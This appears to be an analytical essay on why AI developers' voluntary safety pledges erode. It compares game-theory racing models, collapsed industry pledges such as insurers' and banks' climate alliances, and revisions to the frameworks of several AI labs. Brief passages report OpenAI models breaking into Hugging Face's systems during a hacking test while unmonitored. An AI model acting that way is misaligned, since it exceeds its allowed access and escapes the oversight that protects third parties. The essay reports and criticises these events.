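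Pledges could also collapse without any firm breaking one first. If each of two firms comes to believe that the other is about to race, both have reason to race. Pledges could therefore collapse suddenly without a chain of defections, a shared shock to costs or a change in any firm's threshold. The trigger might be a speech, a rumour or a misread product launch. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint and racing are both possible outcomes, but they don't model what would shift firms from one to the other, and they consider only two identical firms. In a group of six, each developer has to trust five rivals. If it gives each of them an independent 90% chance of keeping its pledge, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

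Public statements suggest that some company leaders see themselves in this middle range. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer it but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. A leader whose firm was in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answers, though. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite in September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If the danger is low, Bessent's forecast only describes the incentives. In the middle range, it can help cause the race it predicts if enough companies believe it.

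The model also contains a different kind of tipping point. Capabilities that are already above the safety level stay dangerous during a pause, and firms give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up. If the gap is large enough, two evenly matched firms keep racing even under the strategy that would otherwise have them pace. With the numbers above, that happens once safety would take more than about 2.3 years to catch up. Firms that race for long enough can therefore lose the option of returning to a safe pace, even if they come to trust each other again.

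### Progress that rivals see late

A grim trigger works only if the firms notice a breach. In September, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Until then, a rival judging OpenAI by its public products would have underestimated the company.

Fudenberg and Koh model this gap by assuming that an internal model becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed gains (1 − g) × L on its rival before the rival can respond. Once the rival finds out, the two firms race, but the one that cheated has a lead and higher profits. A longer lag gives it a larger lead, and a long enough lag makes cheating worth more than pacing. In the middle range, pacing can therefore last only if L is below some limit.

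With the same illustrative numbers, and assuming a constant hazard above the safety level, the longest tolerable lag is about three years at a hazard of 0.08, about one year at 0.06, and zero at 0.05, the lower boundary. Pledges would therefore be most vulnerable to secrecy where the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms may gain by binding themselves to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

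The model assumes that an AI system creates risk only after deployment, which leaves out one of the main reasons to worry about hidden work. OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a test. If internal systems are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret runs part of the risk before it earns anything. This early risk makes cheating somewhat less attractive, but it also exposes the firm's rival to a danger the rival can't see.

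Other models differ on whether openness helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with μ at 3 and e at 1 run no risk when they know nothing about capabilities. The chance of disaster rises to about 15% if each team knows its own capability, and to about 30% if each also knows the other's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* later found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads decide who wins. When small leads matter less, teams may benefit from learning that they are too far apart for a close race.

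The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) finds a different drawback. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own) is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is high enough, a firm can gain by stopping first, because its rival will probably follow. At levels of trust in between, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect.

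Faster news can remove that middle case. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, both race forever. Below about 0.6 periods, it is worthwhile for one firm to stop first in the hope that the other will follow. In a distrustful industry, slightly better monitoring could therefore do harm, while much better monitoring would help.

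The July and September papers differ because firms use the information differently in each model. In the September model, firms can resume racing, so quick detection lets them punish a cheat. In the July model, a firm that has stopped can't resume, so detection can't lead to punishment, and a firm learns only that its rival has stopped.

### Warnings that rivals distrust

Developers could also try to change each other's expectations by sharing evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines why this may fail. In its model, two competing labs each have a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

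A lab has reason to suspect that a competitor's warning is exaggerated, since the competitor benefits if the lab slows down. Labs also require too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear falling behind. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, in which even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A lab that discloses only its most alarming results makes matters worse, because its rival then trusts the shared evidence less.

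According to the model, warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. A developer with a long lead may be the first to see a new danger, but its warning is less credible because the companies it needs to convince are still far from being able to check.

A verified warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that the sender has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a competitor that may respond by bringing forward its next research investment. The net effect is still favourable if the sender's only reward is a lower risk of a shared accident, because the sender would stay silent if it expected the rival's acceleration to outweigh the protection from the warning. This result can fail once outsiders reward developers for reporting, because a company may then issue warnings that benefit it but raise the total risk.

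Whether an accident would slow the race depends partly on what the loser keeps. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a higher hazard favours pacing, because the slower firm still has profits that a disaster would destroy and so has its own reason to avoid one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster may convince every player that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, but each still loses almost everything by coming second. The pressure to deploy first therefore hardly changes, unless the disaster leads governments to impose liability or leads the players to agree to share the winnings.

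## Industry pledges that collapsed before, and how to tell imitation from a shared shock

When several companies drop a pledge within a few months, the dates alone aren't enough to explain why. Each company may have left because others had, as in a cascade. They may all have reacted to the same outside event. Or each may have been losing interest for years, and several happened to quit at about the same time. A sudden change in what the companies expect of one another, which Fudenberg and Koh's September model allows, would look much the same from outside.

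The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked when a researcher who observes a group's behaviour can infer that the group's average behaviour influences its members. He later illustrated the problem with a person and their mirror image, which always move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell by watching them whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

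A little arithmetic shows why more watching doesn't help. Let m be the share of companies that drop a pledge, a the share that outside conditions would drive out on their own, and b the strength of each company's response to the rest. Then m = a + bm, so

m = a/(1 − b).

If a is 0.6 and b is 0, meaning no company imitates another, 60% of the companies leave. The same share leaves if a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, or if a is 0.06 and b is 0.9. In the last case, outside conditions alone would have driven out only 6%, but an observer who sees only the total can't tell which case occurred.

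Manski found that researchers cannot make the inference unless they already know whose behaviour each member watches. An insurer might watch its largest competitors, other companies in its own country, or every signatory, and a researcher who guesses wrong can find imitation where there was none.

Dates and differences between companies can help distinguish the three accounts. An imitator has to act after the company it copies, and an outside event threatens some companies more than others.

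| | Imitation | Shared shock | Separate slow declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of exits | Spreads from early leavers to members that watch them, including some that face little outside pressure | Most exposed members first | No consistent order |
| Timing | Exits follow other exits, even without outside news | Exits bunch after the event, with few before it | Conduct worsens well before anyone leaves |
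| Stated reasons | Later leavers mention earlier departures | Leavers mention the event or the risk it created | Cost or changed priorities, or none because nobody formally leaves |
| Those who stay | Members with much to lose by leaving, whatever their exposure | Members that the event barely touches | Most members, at least on paper |

A company's stated reasons for leaving a pledge are the weakest of these clues. Companies choose their words with lawyers, and a company accused of acting in concert with its competitors has a particular reason not to say it left because they did.

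### The insurers' climate alliance, 2023

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which began in July 2021. Its members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions connected with the businesses they insure to net zero by 2050. The eight founders were all European (Allianz, Aviva, AXA, Generali, Munich Re, SCOR, Swiss Re and Zurich), and no US insurer ever joined.

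| Date | What happened | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | High point | 30 |
| 31 March to 28 April | Munich Re, Zurich and Hannover Re leave, Beneva joins | 28 |
| 16 May | 23 Republican state attorneys general write to the members | 28 |
| 22 to 30 May | Eleven companies leave, including Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz and SCOR | 17 |
| By 7 June | Three more have gone | 14 |
| By the end of July | Three more have gone | 11 |
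| 25 April 2024 | UNEP discontinues the alliance | None |

In their letter of 16 May, the attorneys general asked for documents and suggested that the members' joint commitments might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to limit competition by agreement. The early exits can't have been a response to the letter, because Munich Re (2023) had left more than six weeks before. But Munich Re blamed antitrust risk, so the threat was already affecting decisions before the letter. Munich Re earned 43% of its property and casualty reinsurance premiums in the US, and Hannover Re earned the same share in North America (Dyson, 2023). For Zurich's property and casualty business, excluding an affiliated group, the North American share was 48.5%. So companies with a lot to lose in American courts left first, as we would expect from a shared shock, although Zurich gave a different reason and Hannover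 Re gave none.

No other member left for more than three weeks, and one company even joined. That was time enough for others to follow if the departure of two founders had been enough to start a cascade. On 22 May, within a week of the letter, Swiss Re became the fourth member to leave (Rives, 2023). AXA, whose chief risk officer had chaired the alliance, left on 25 May, the same day as Allianz and SCOR, according to *Allianz decides to leave Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (Wilkes, Hübner and Sims, 2023). *Allianz, AXA, QBE, Sompo resign* (Intelligent Insurer, 2023) reported that six of the eight founders had left by the next day. The letter explains the timing of this second wave far better than the April exits do.

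Imitation probably made the wave larger. After the first exits, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that losing big founders could drive out other members "even where US antitrust risks are not a material factor", according to Intelligent Insurer's *Another Big 4 reinsurer leaves net zero alliance*. In a second article, Dyson (2023) quoted the Spanish insurer Grupo Catalana Occidente, which noted "the recent departures" when it announced its own. That is one company out of at least seventeen, but few companies under an antitrust threat would admit that other departures influenced them.

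The early exits also influenced the letter. In a press release, the Utah Attorney General (2023) cited the departures of Munich Re and Zurich as a sign that insurers were realising how problematic membership was, and repeated Munich Re's statement about antitrust risk. The first companies to leave had given the attorneys general an argument against the remaining members. When one company's exit strengthens the outside pressure on the others, imitation and shared shock are no longer separate causes, and a researcher who treats the letter as purely external will underestimate how much the companies affected one another.

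Rives and Barrett (2023) found that many of the European companies that left collected a significant share of their premiums in the US. UNEP's *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* also pointed to members with significant US business. Aviva and Generali were the only founders still in the alliance in June. Aviva had said that companies cannot reach net zero in isolation, and both later joined UNEP's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024), the alliance's looser successor. They may have believed in joint action more than the others, or had less business in the US. Dyson's premium figures cover only companies that left, so they can't show which explanation is right.

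After leaving the alliance, Munich Re kept its own climate targets, and Mapfre and MS&AD said they still aimed for net zero by 2050. The legal threat was directed at joint commitments by competitors, so a company could avoid most of it by making the same commitment alone. The drop in membership therefore overstates how many insurers abandoned the promise itself.

### The banks' climate alliance, 2024 to 2025

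The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was much larger. It started in 2021 with 43 banks and by October 2024 had 144, with $74 trillion in assets, 41% of the world total (Iyer and Tan, 2025, *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency for banks*).

Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. On 6 December Goldman Sachs announced that it was leaving the banks' climate alliance, and Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. JPMorgan was the last of the six largest US banks to leave, in the second week of January 2025, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). Five big Canadian banks had left by 21 January, according to BankTrack (2025). Royal Bank of Canada, the country's largest, left later that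 month. Macquarie of Australia and five Japanese banks had left by early April, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in July and August.

By then the alliance's membership had fallen by 13% to 125, and its members' combined assets had fallen by about 45% to $41 trillion. The alliance suspended its activities in late August, and Jessop (2025) reported on 3 October that the remaining members had voted to close it. Most members therefore never left individually but ended the alliance together after the biggest banks had gone.

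The change of government is the best explanation for when the exits began. Republican politicians had been attacking the alliance for years, and several of the same US banks had threatened to leave in 2022 over stricter rules. The alliance then assured them that it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*, and they stayed. In April 2025 it made a larger concession by dropping the requirement that members align with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, ESG Dive (2025) reported, but the exits continued. Concessions could keep the banks in when they objected to the rules, but not once membership itself had become a political liability.

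The order in which each country's banks left also roughly follows their exposure to American politics. US banks risked lawsuits and blacklisting by Republican officials. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that large European Union banks with sizeable American business were worried about being accused of bias against oil, while ING, ABN Amro, Swedbank, SEB and Danske Bank openly supported the alliance as late as August. EU law includes a net-zero target, so these northern European banks had less to fear from staying and may have risked more by leaving.

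Exposure explains the later exits less well. Barclays said the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". EU bank executives had valued membership partly because it gave them access to other banks. Each exit reduced that access, so the exits reinforced one another. Leaving still had drawbacks. HSBC lost several environmentally minded customers, and BNP Paribas was reluctant to attract publicity by leaving. The secretariat may also have encouraged departures. In a letter of 31 December 2024, described in Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance*, it told members to expect more US exits.

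Share prices are evidence that doesn't depend on what banks say. Hartanto et al. examined 102 listed banks around the exits between December 2024 and August 2025, looking for abnormal returns, or price movements beyond what a bank's usual relationship with the market would predict. The banks that left gained nothing on average, though US banks that left tended to do better than the others. On several exit dates, the shares of banks still in the alliance fell. Investors seem to have thought that each departure made staying more costly, as the imitation account requires.

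But an exit can also reveal how strong the political pressure has become, and that news would hurt the remaining members even if no bank cared what the others did. The fall in share prices is therefore compatible with both explanations. *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) also found that exits had no significant effect on the share prices of the banks that left, but that founding members' shares had fallen about 2% when they joined. Investors apparently expected the original pledge to cost banks money, and later stopped expecting this.

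As with the insurers, the exits don't reliably show how the banks behaved. Despite the exits, the six largest Wall Street banks provided $73 billion to oil, gas and coal projects from January to 1 August 2025, 25% less than in the same months of 2024. Low oil prices were probably the main reason for the drop.

### The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising

American distillers voluntarily kept liquor advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. They had offered the ban to appease people angry about the end of Prohibition, and brewers and winemakers never joined them. The trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, ended the ban on 7 November 1996. An eight-member board representing about 90% of the spirits sold in the US voted unanimously to end it, according to Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998).

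The pressure had built slowly. Annual US sales of spirits fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Spirits' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% in 1970 to 29% in 1995, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. In the earlier formula, this pressure is part of c, the fixed cost of keeping a pledge, because the competitors who gained from the ban had never signed it.

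Seagram, which sold Absolut vodka and Crown Royal whiskey, moved first. In a 27-page memo in autumn 1995, its executives planned to start advertising on cable channels and local stations without announcing that it was abandoning the ban. A Crown Royal commercial ran during a little-watched equestrian event on cable in March 1996, and on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. By October Seagram was also advertising on radio, and Sidney Frank Importing had followed. Paddington, a subsidiary of the British group Grand Metropolitan, was asking local stations about airtime. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that most members of the association wanted to end the ban. The vote came eight months after Seagram's first commercial.

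That looks like a short cascade. Domecq Importers had broken the ban earlier, advertising its brandy on Spanish-language television for years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* noted, but those commercials caused little controversy and no rush to imitate them. Seagram's commercials drew national news coverage and a rebuke from President Clinton. Seagram's rivals could see that a leading member had broken the ban and that the government had done little more than complain.

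Still, the rivals had their own reasons to leave. Brown-Forman, which sold Jack Daniel's, and IDV, Paddington's parent within Grand Metropolitan, favoured ending the ban, and IDV wanted "a level playing field" with beer. Their complaint was about brewers, not Seagram. Seagram may mainly have shown its rivals that they could do what they already wanted. Seventeen years of falling sales explain why the distillers were close to their thresholds, but can't explain why the ban ended in 1996.

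Political pressure can't explain the end of the ban either. In June 1996 Clinton publicly urged Seagram to return to it, and a congressman proposed making it law. The distillers did get legal help on 13 May 1996, when the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices. The ruling made it much harder for Congress to impose a ban if the voluntary one ended, and *Regulation* calls it a major stimulus for the November decision. But Seagram had written its memo months earlier and broadcast its first commercial two months before the ruling, so the ruling could have influenced only the companies that followed.

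The association's board was unanimous, but the television networks had their own policy of refusing liquor advertisements. New regulation of alcohol advertising might also have put their income from beer commercials at risk. ABC, CBS and Fox continued to refuse the advertisements, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. In April 1998, seventeen months after the vote, Seagram was still among the few distillers on English-language television, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. NBC broke with the networks' practice in December 2001 by airing a Smirnoff vodka commercial, but abandoned its plan to run liquor advertisements in March 2002 after members of Congress objected, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The distillers' pledge had collapsed in eight months, but what viewers saw changed much more slowly because the networks had different incentives and could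 still refuse the advertisements.

### Pledges that nobody leaves

A pledge can also fail while its membership stays intact. In 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. The industry had a bad public image, and an accident at any one company hurt the reputation of them all. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members pollute less. They compared the toxic emissions reported by members' and non-members' facilities from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of production.

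Members improved more slowly than non-members, but their emissions didn't necessarily rise. Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the whole industry was getting cleaner over these years, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

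Erosion doesn't fully describe this case, however, because some members may never have intended to do much. A researcher wouldn't find a date on which they defected. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection as well as free riding. Companies with poor records gain most from a respectable label, so they may be the most eager to join. The association later required outside verification, and Andrew King reported in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that members had since become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

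Laboratory experiments show how a gradual decline can come from people reacting to one another. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied 140 participants playing a public goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, participants had new partners and 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor lost a net 0.6.

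In a separate task, the participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, so the researchers didn't have to infer their preferences from the repeated game. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more, and about 23% gave nothing whatever the others did. During the repeated game, participants estimated what the others would contribute. Fischbacher and Gächter used these estimates and the stated preferences to simulate how contributions would develop.

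Contributions fell mainly because people wanted to give somewhat less than the others, rather than because some players were selfish or because people grew more pessimistic about what others would do. In a simplified example where everyone contributes 80% of the previous round's average, an average of 10 tokens becomes 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and is about 1 after ten rounds. On Schelling's kind of graph, the line has a slope of 0.8 and lies below the diagonal everywhere except at zero. Zero is the only resting point and there is no tipping point, so cooperation declines wherever it starts.

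A slow decline therefore doesn't prove that companies are ignoring their rivals. If each developer keeps its safeguards slightly weaker than the industry average, imitation can gradually weaken safeguards across the industry without a cascade. The experiment can't show that real firms behave this way, because its participants were anonymous strangers with small sums at stake, while companies know one another, bargain in public and have reputations to lose.

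### Drift inside each firm

In the threshold model, a company knows when it is breaking its promise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, on earlier flights. The shuttle survived each time, and the people responsible gradually came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. The night before the last launch, engineers who feared that cold weather would make the seals fail found they had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas before they had been expected to prove a launch safe. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone choosing profit over safety, because the people involved sincerely believe they are still meeting the standard.

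*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI developers. It describes four mechanisms, illustrated by *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. First, pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Second, past success creates false confidence, as when developers trust their tests because a model they released caused no disaster. Third, the division of work keeps warnings from people who could act on them. At Three Mile Island, operators had handled small faults informally for years without reporting them. Fourth, outside oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and AI developers likewise write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks.

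Under this account, a developer could follow every step of its framework and still become less safe, because the meaning of "acceptable" would change while the text stayed the same. This could happen without the developer watching its rivals, although competition would add to the pressure. If several developers' standards slipped at similar speeds, their pledges would seem to weaken together.

A list of famous disasters makes the evidence that drift leads to catastrophe look stronger than it is. Suppose that 90 of 100 companies in dangerous industries drift into risky shortcuts and three of those 90 have a disaster. Someone who investigates only the three disasters will find drift every time and may conclude that it leads to catastrophe, though 87 companies drifted without one. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede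 that the cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in all five industries it examined, but studies that set out to apply the concept are likely to find it.

The account is also hard to refute before a disaster happens, because a developer may be drifting whether it loosens its framework or leaves it unchanged and complies fully. Barkett and colleagues accept that departures of safety researchers and repeated policy revisions are equally consistent with companies learning from experience. They add that AI developers discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness alone is enough.

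They do suggest a way to tell learning from drift, which researchers could apply to successive versions of AI developers' frameworks. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety, and the capability levels that trigger safeguards should become more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive. Comparing the dates of revisions and competitive events would also help to test for imitation, since a rival's weakened pledge is itself a competitive event. But the categories can overlap. A rival's release of a powerful model without visible harm increases the commercial pressure on other developers and also gives them information, possibly misleading, about how dangerous such models are.

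## How AI developers' pledges weakened between 2023 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks for its Summer 2026 index. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and added survey answers from the five companies that responded. Its seven reviewers graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

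The institute wants much stronger limits on AI, and its grades partly reflect that. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported.

The grades also poorly reflect how the pledges to pause changed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that reported it had dropped its only firm promise to halt. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−, although one reviewer blamed it for undermining other developers' frameworks. An appendix that quotes the old and new texts is more useful because readers can check the changes without relying on the reviewers' opinions.

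### The promises, version by version

The table combines the wording in that appendix with the dates of the frameworks.

| Date | Developer | What the company promised about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | To pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, except in an extreme emergency |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | To release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower |
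| 2024 | Google DeepMind | That it "would put on hold" further deployment or development |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The same pause, but with possibly weaker safeguards if a rival raced ahead without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | That its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold |
| February 2025 | Meta | To stop development at its "critical" level and withhold release at its "high" level |
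| April 2025 | OpenAI | To halt development at the "Critical" level until safeguards were ready, with possible adjustments if a rival was careless |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Nothing about putting work on hold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | To delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead |
| April 2026 | Meta | To develop and deploy such models "with mitigations" |

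Google DeepMind's retreat is the easiest to follow. The company wrote "would" in the first version of its commitment, weakened it to "may" in the second, and dropped the commitment in the third. METR's comparison of December 2025, three months after the third version, still credited the company with conditions for halting both development and deployment. That is partly compatible with the third version, because Google still promises to release a model only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. But it no longer commits to stopping work on a model that fails that review.

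OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 release rules differed less than the change in wording suggests. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI measured risk after safeguards, so it could already release a dangerous model once safeguards had lowered the risk enough. The 2025 rule replaced the required score with a judgement that the risks were "sufficiently minimized". The larger change was the competitor clause, which made the safeguards depend on what rivals did.

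Meta replaced the instruction "Stop" in its old framework with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Its Chief AI Officer can still demand more safeguards before approving a model, and could presumably hold it back until they were in place, but the framework no longer requires Meta's officers to stop development or withhold a release.

xAI had no such promise to withdraw. In its framework of August 2025, it argues that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular test has identified.

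### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism, partly because the company had invented this kind of framework. Its original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each for models of a certain capability. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, planning to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

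When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its safety policy on 24 February 2026, it said it had hoped the old one would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. If a model crossed a danger threshold, Anthropic planned to use that as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected that by the time the most demanding safeguards were due, the dangers would be obvious and governments would be helping.

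The company says the first two hopes were largely fulfilled. To meet ASL-3, it built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has applied that level to relevant models since May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

The thresholds did much less to create agreement about the risks, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

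Governments didn't provide the help Anthropic had expected either. The company said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

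Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and instead rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels.

The rewrite removed other commitments besides the pause. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to specify safeguards two levels ahead and now specifies them only for the next level. It had committed to protecting against theft by state-backed hackers, and now recommends that protection for the whole industry instead. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a formal case that the risks were under control. The new policy drops that requirement and sets a single, higher threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress,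 at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why, and added sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets.

The change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models but left the safeguards on its current ones in place. Anthropic now promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy and an anonymous channel for staff to report violations.

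Anthropic offered more information in return for the lost commitments. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it considers nonbinding but publicly grades itself on. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it estimates the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut significant information from the public version. Once a year, another outside party checks whether the company has followed its procedures.

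Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from an implied unilateral pause its biggest change, according to GovAI. He stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

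None of these reasons depends on how many rivals had already dropped their pledges. Anthropic said the one-sided pause it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Fudenberg and Koh's September model describes this reasoning better than Schelling's does, because in their model a firm's expectations about its rivals can be enough to end restraint.

Anthropic released the policy on the day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The ultimatum is unlikely to have prompted the policy. It concerned what the military could do with Claude, and Anthropic published the policy with its first Risk Report and a roadmap, documents it could hardly have written in a day.

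### Whether the old promise was ever binding

Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was firm. Many readers did believe this, and GovAI agrees that the company failed to correct them. Anthropic called its policy a living document, but a reader could reasonably have expected the company to revise its tests and safeguards while keeping the promise. On this view, a promise that a company drops before it becomes hard to keep was in effect only a statement of intent, and the new commitments also deserve less trust because Anthropic can rewrite them just as easily.

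Anthropic's defenders can point out that the promise always had an exception, and that the competitor clause of October 2024 made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, which is a poor way to tell the public that a prominent promise may not hold, and this was roughly the critics' complaint.

GovAI's two researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but this would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. It could also drop the promise, say so openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

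If well-informed observers didn't expect a pause, removing the promise probably changed Anthropic's future conduct very little. But their doubt also means that the promise had always protected the public less than many people thought.

GovAI also identified a real loss. A company that breaks a promise to pause by releasing a dangerous model can expect public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. The reaction will be weaker if the company instead publishes a report admitting to an unacceptable risk and then releases the model. In the earlier formula, Anthropic reduced v, the harm it would suffer from going ahead.

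The researchers thought that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what its rivals did, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the goals in its roadmap, or requiring board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it argues that only collective action can solve the problem. Under the new policy, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

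### Failures that a framework doesn't catch

A developer can have a serious failure without breaking any written promise. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

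This explanation shows a weakness of if-then commitments. They require a safeguard only after the developer has recognised the danger, so a company that underestimates its model can omit the safeguard and still believe it is following its framework. Under the rule used here, the incident is not a defection, because no outsider has shown that OpenAI broke its pause commitment, but it was more serious than many changes of wording.

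Testing can also come too late without violating a rule. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used a model widely before outside testers finished assessing its dangers.

xAI's framework makes a breach difficult to establish for another reason. It contains numerical limits for loss of control and for weapons risks, which is more than most companies offer, but xAI doesn't say which safeguards it would add if a model exceeded them. If a model did exceed a limit, critics could call its release a breach, and xAI could answer that its framework allows the benefits to outweigh the risk.

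### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

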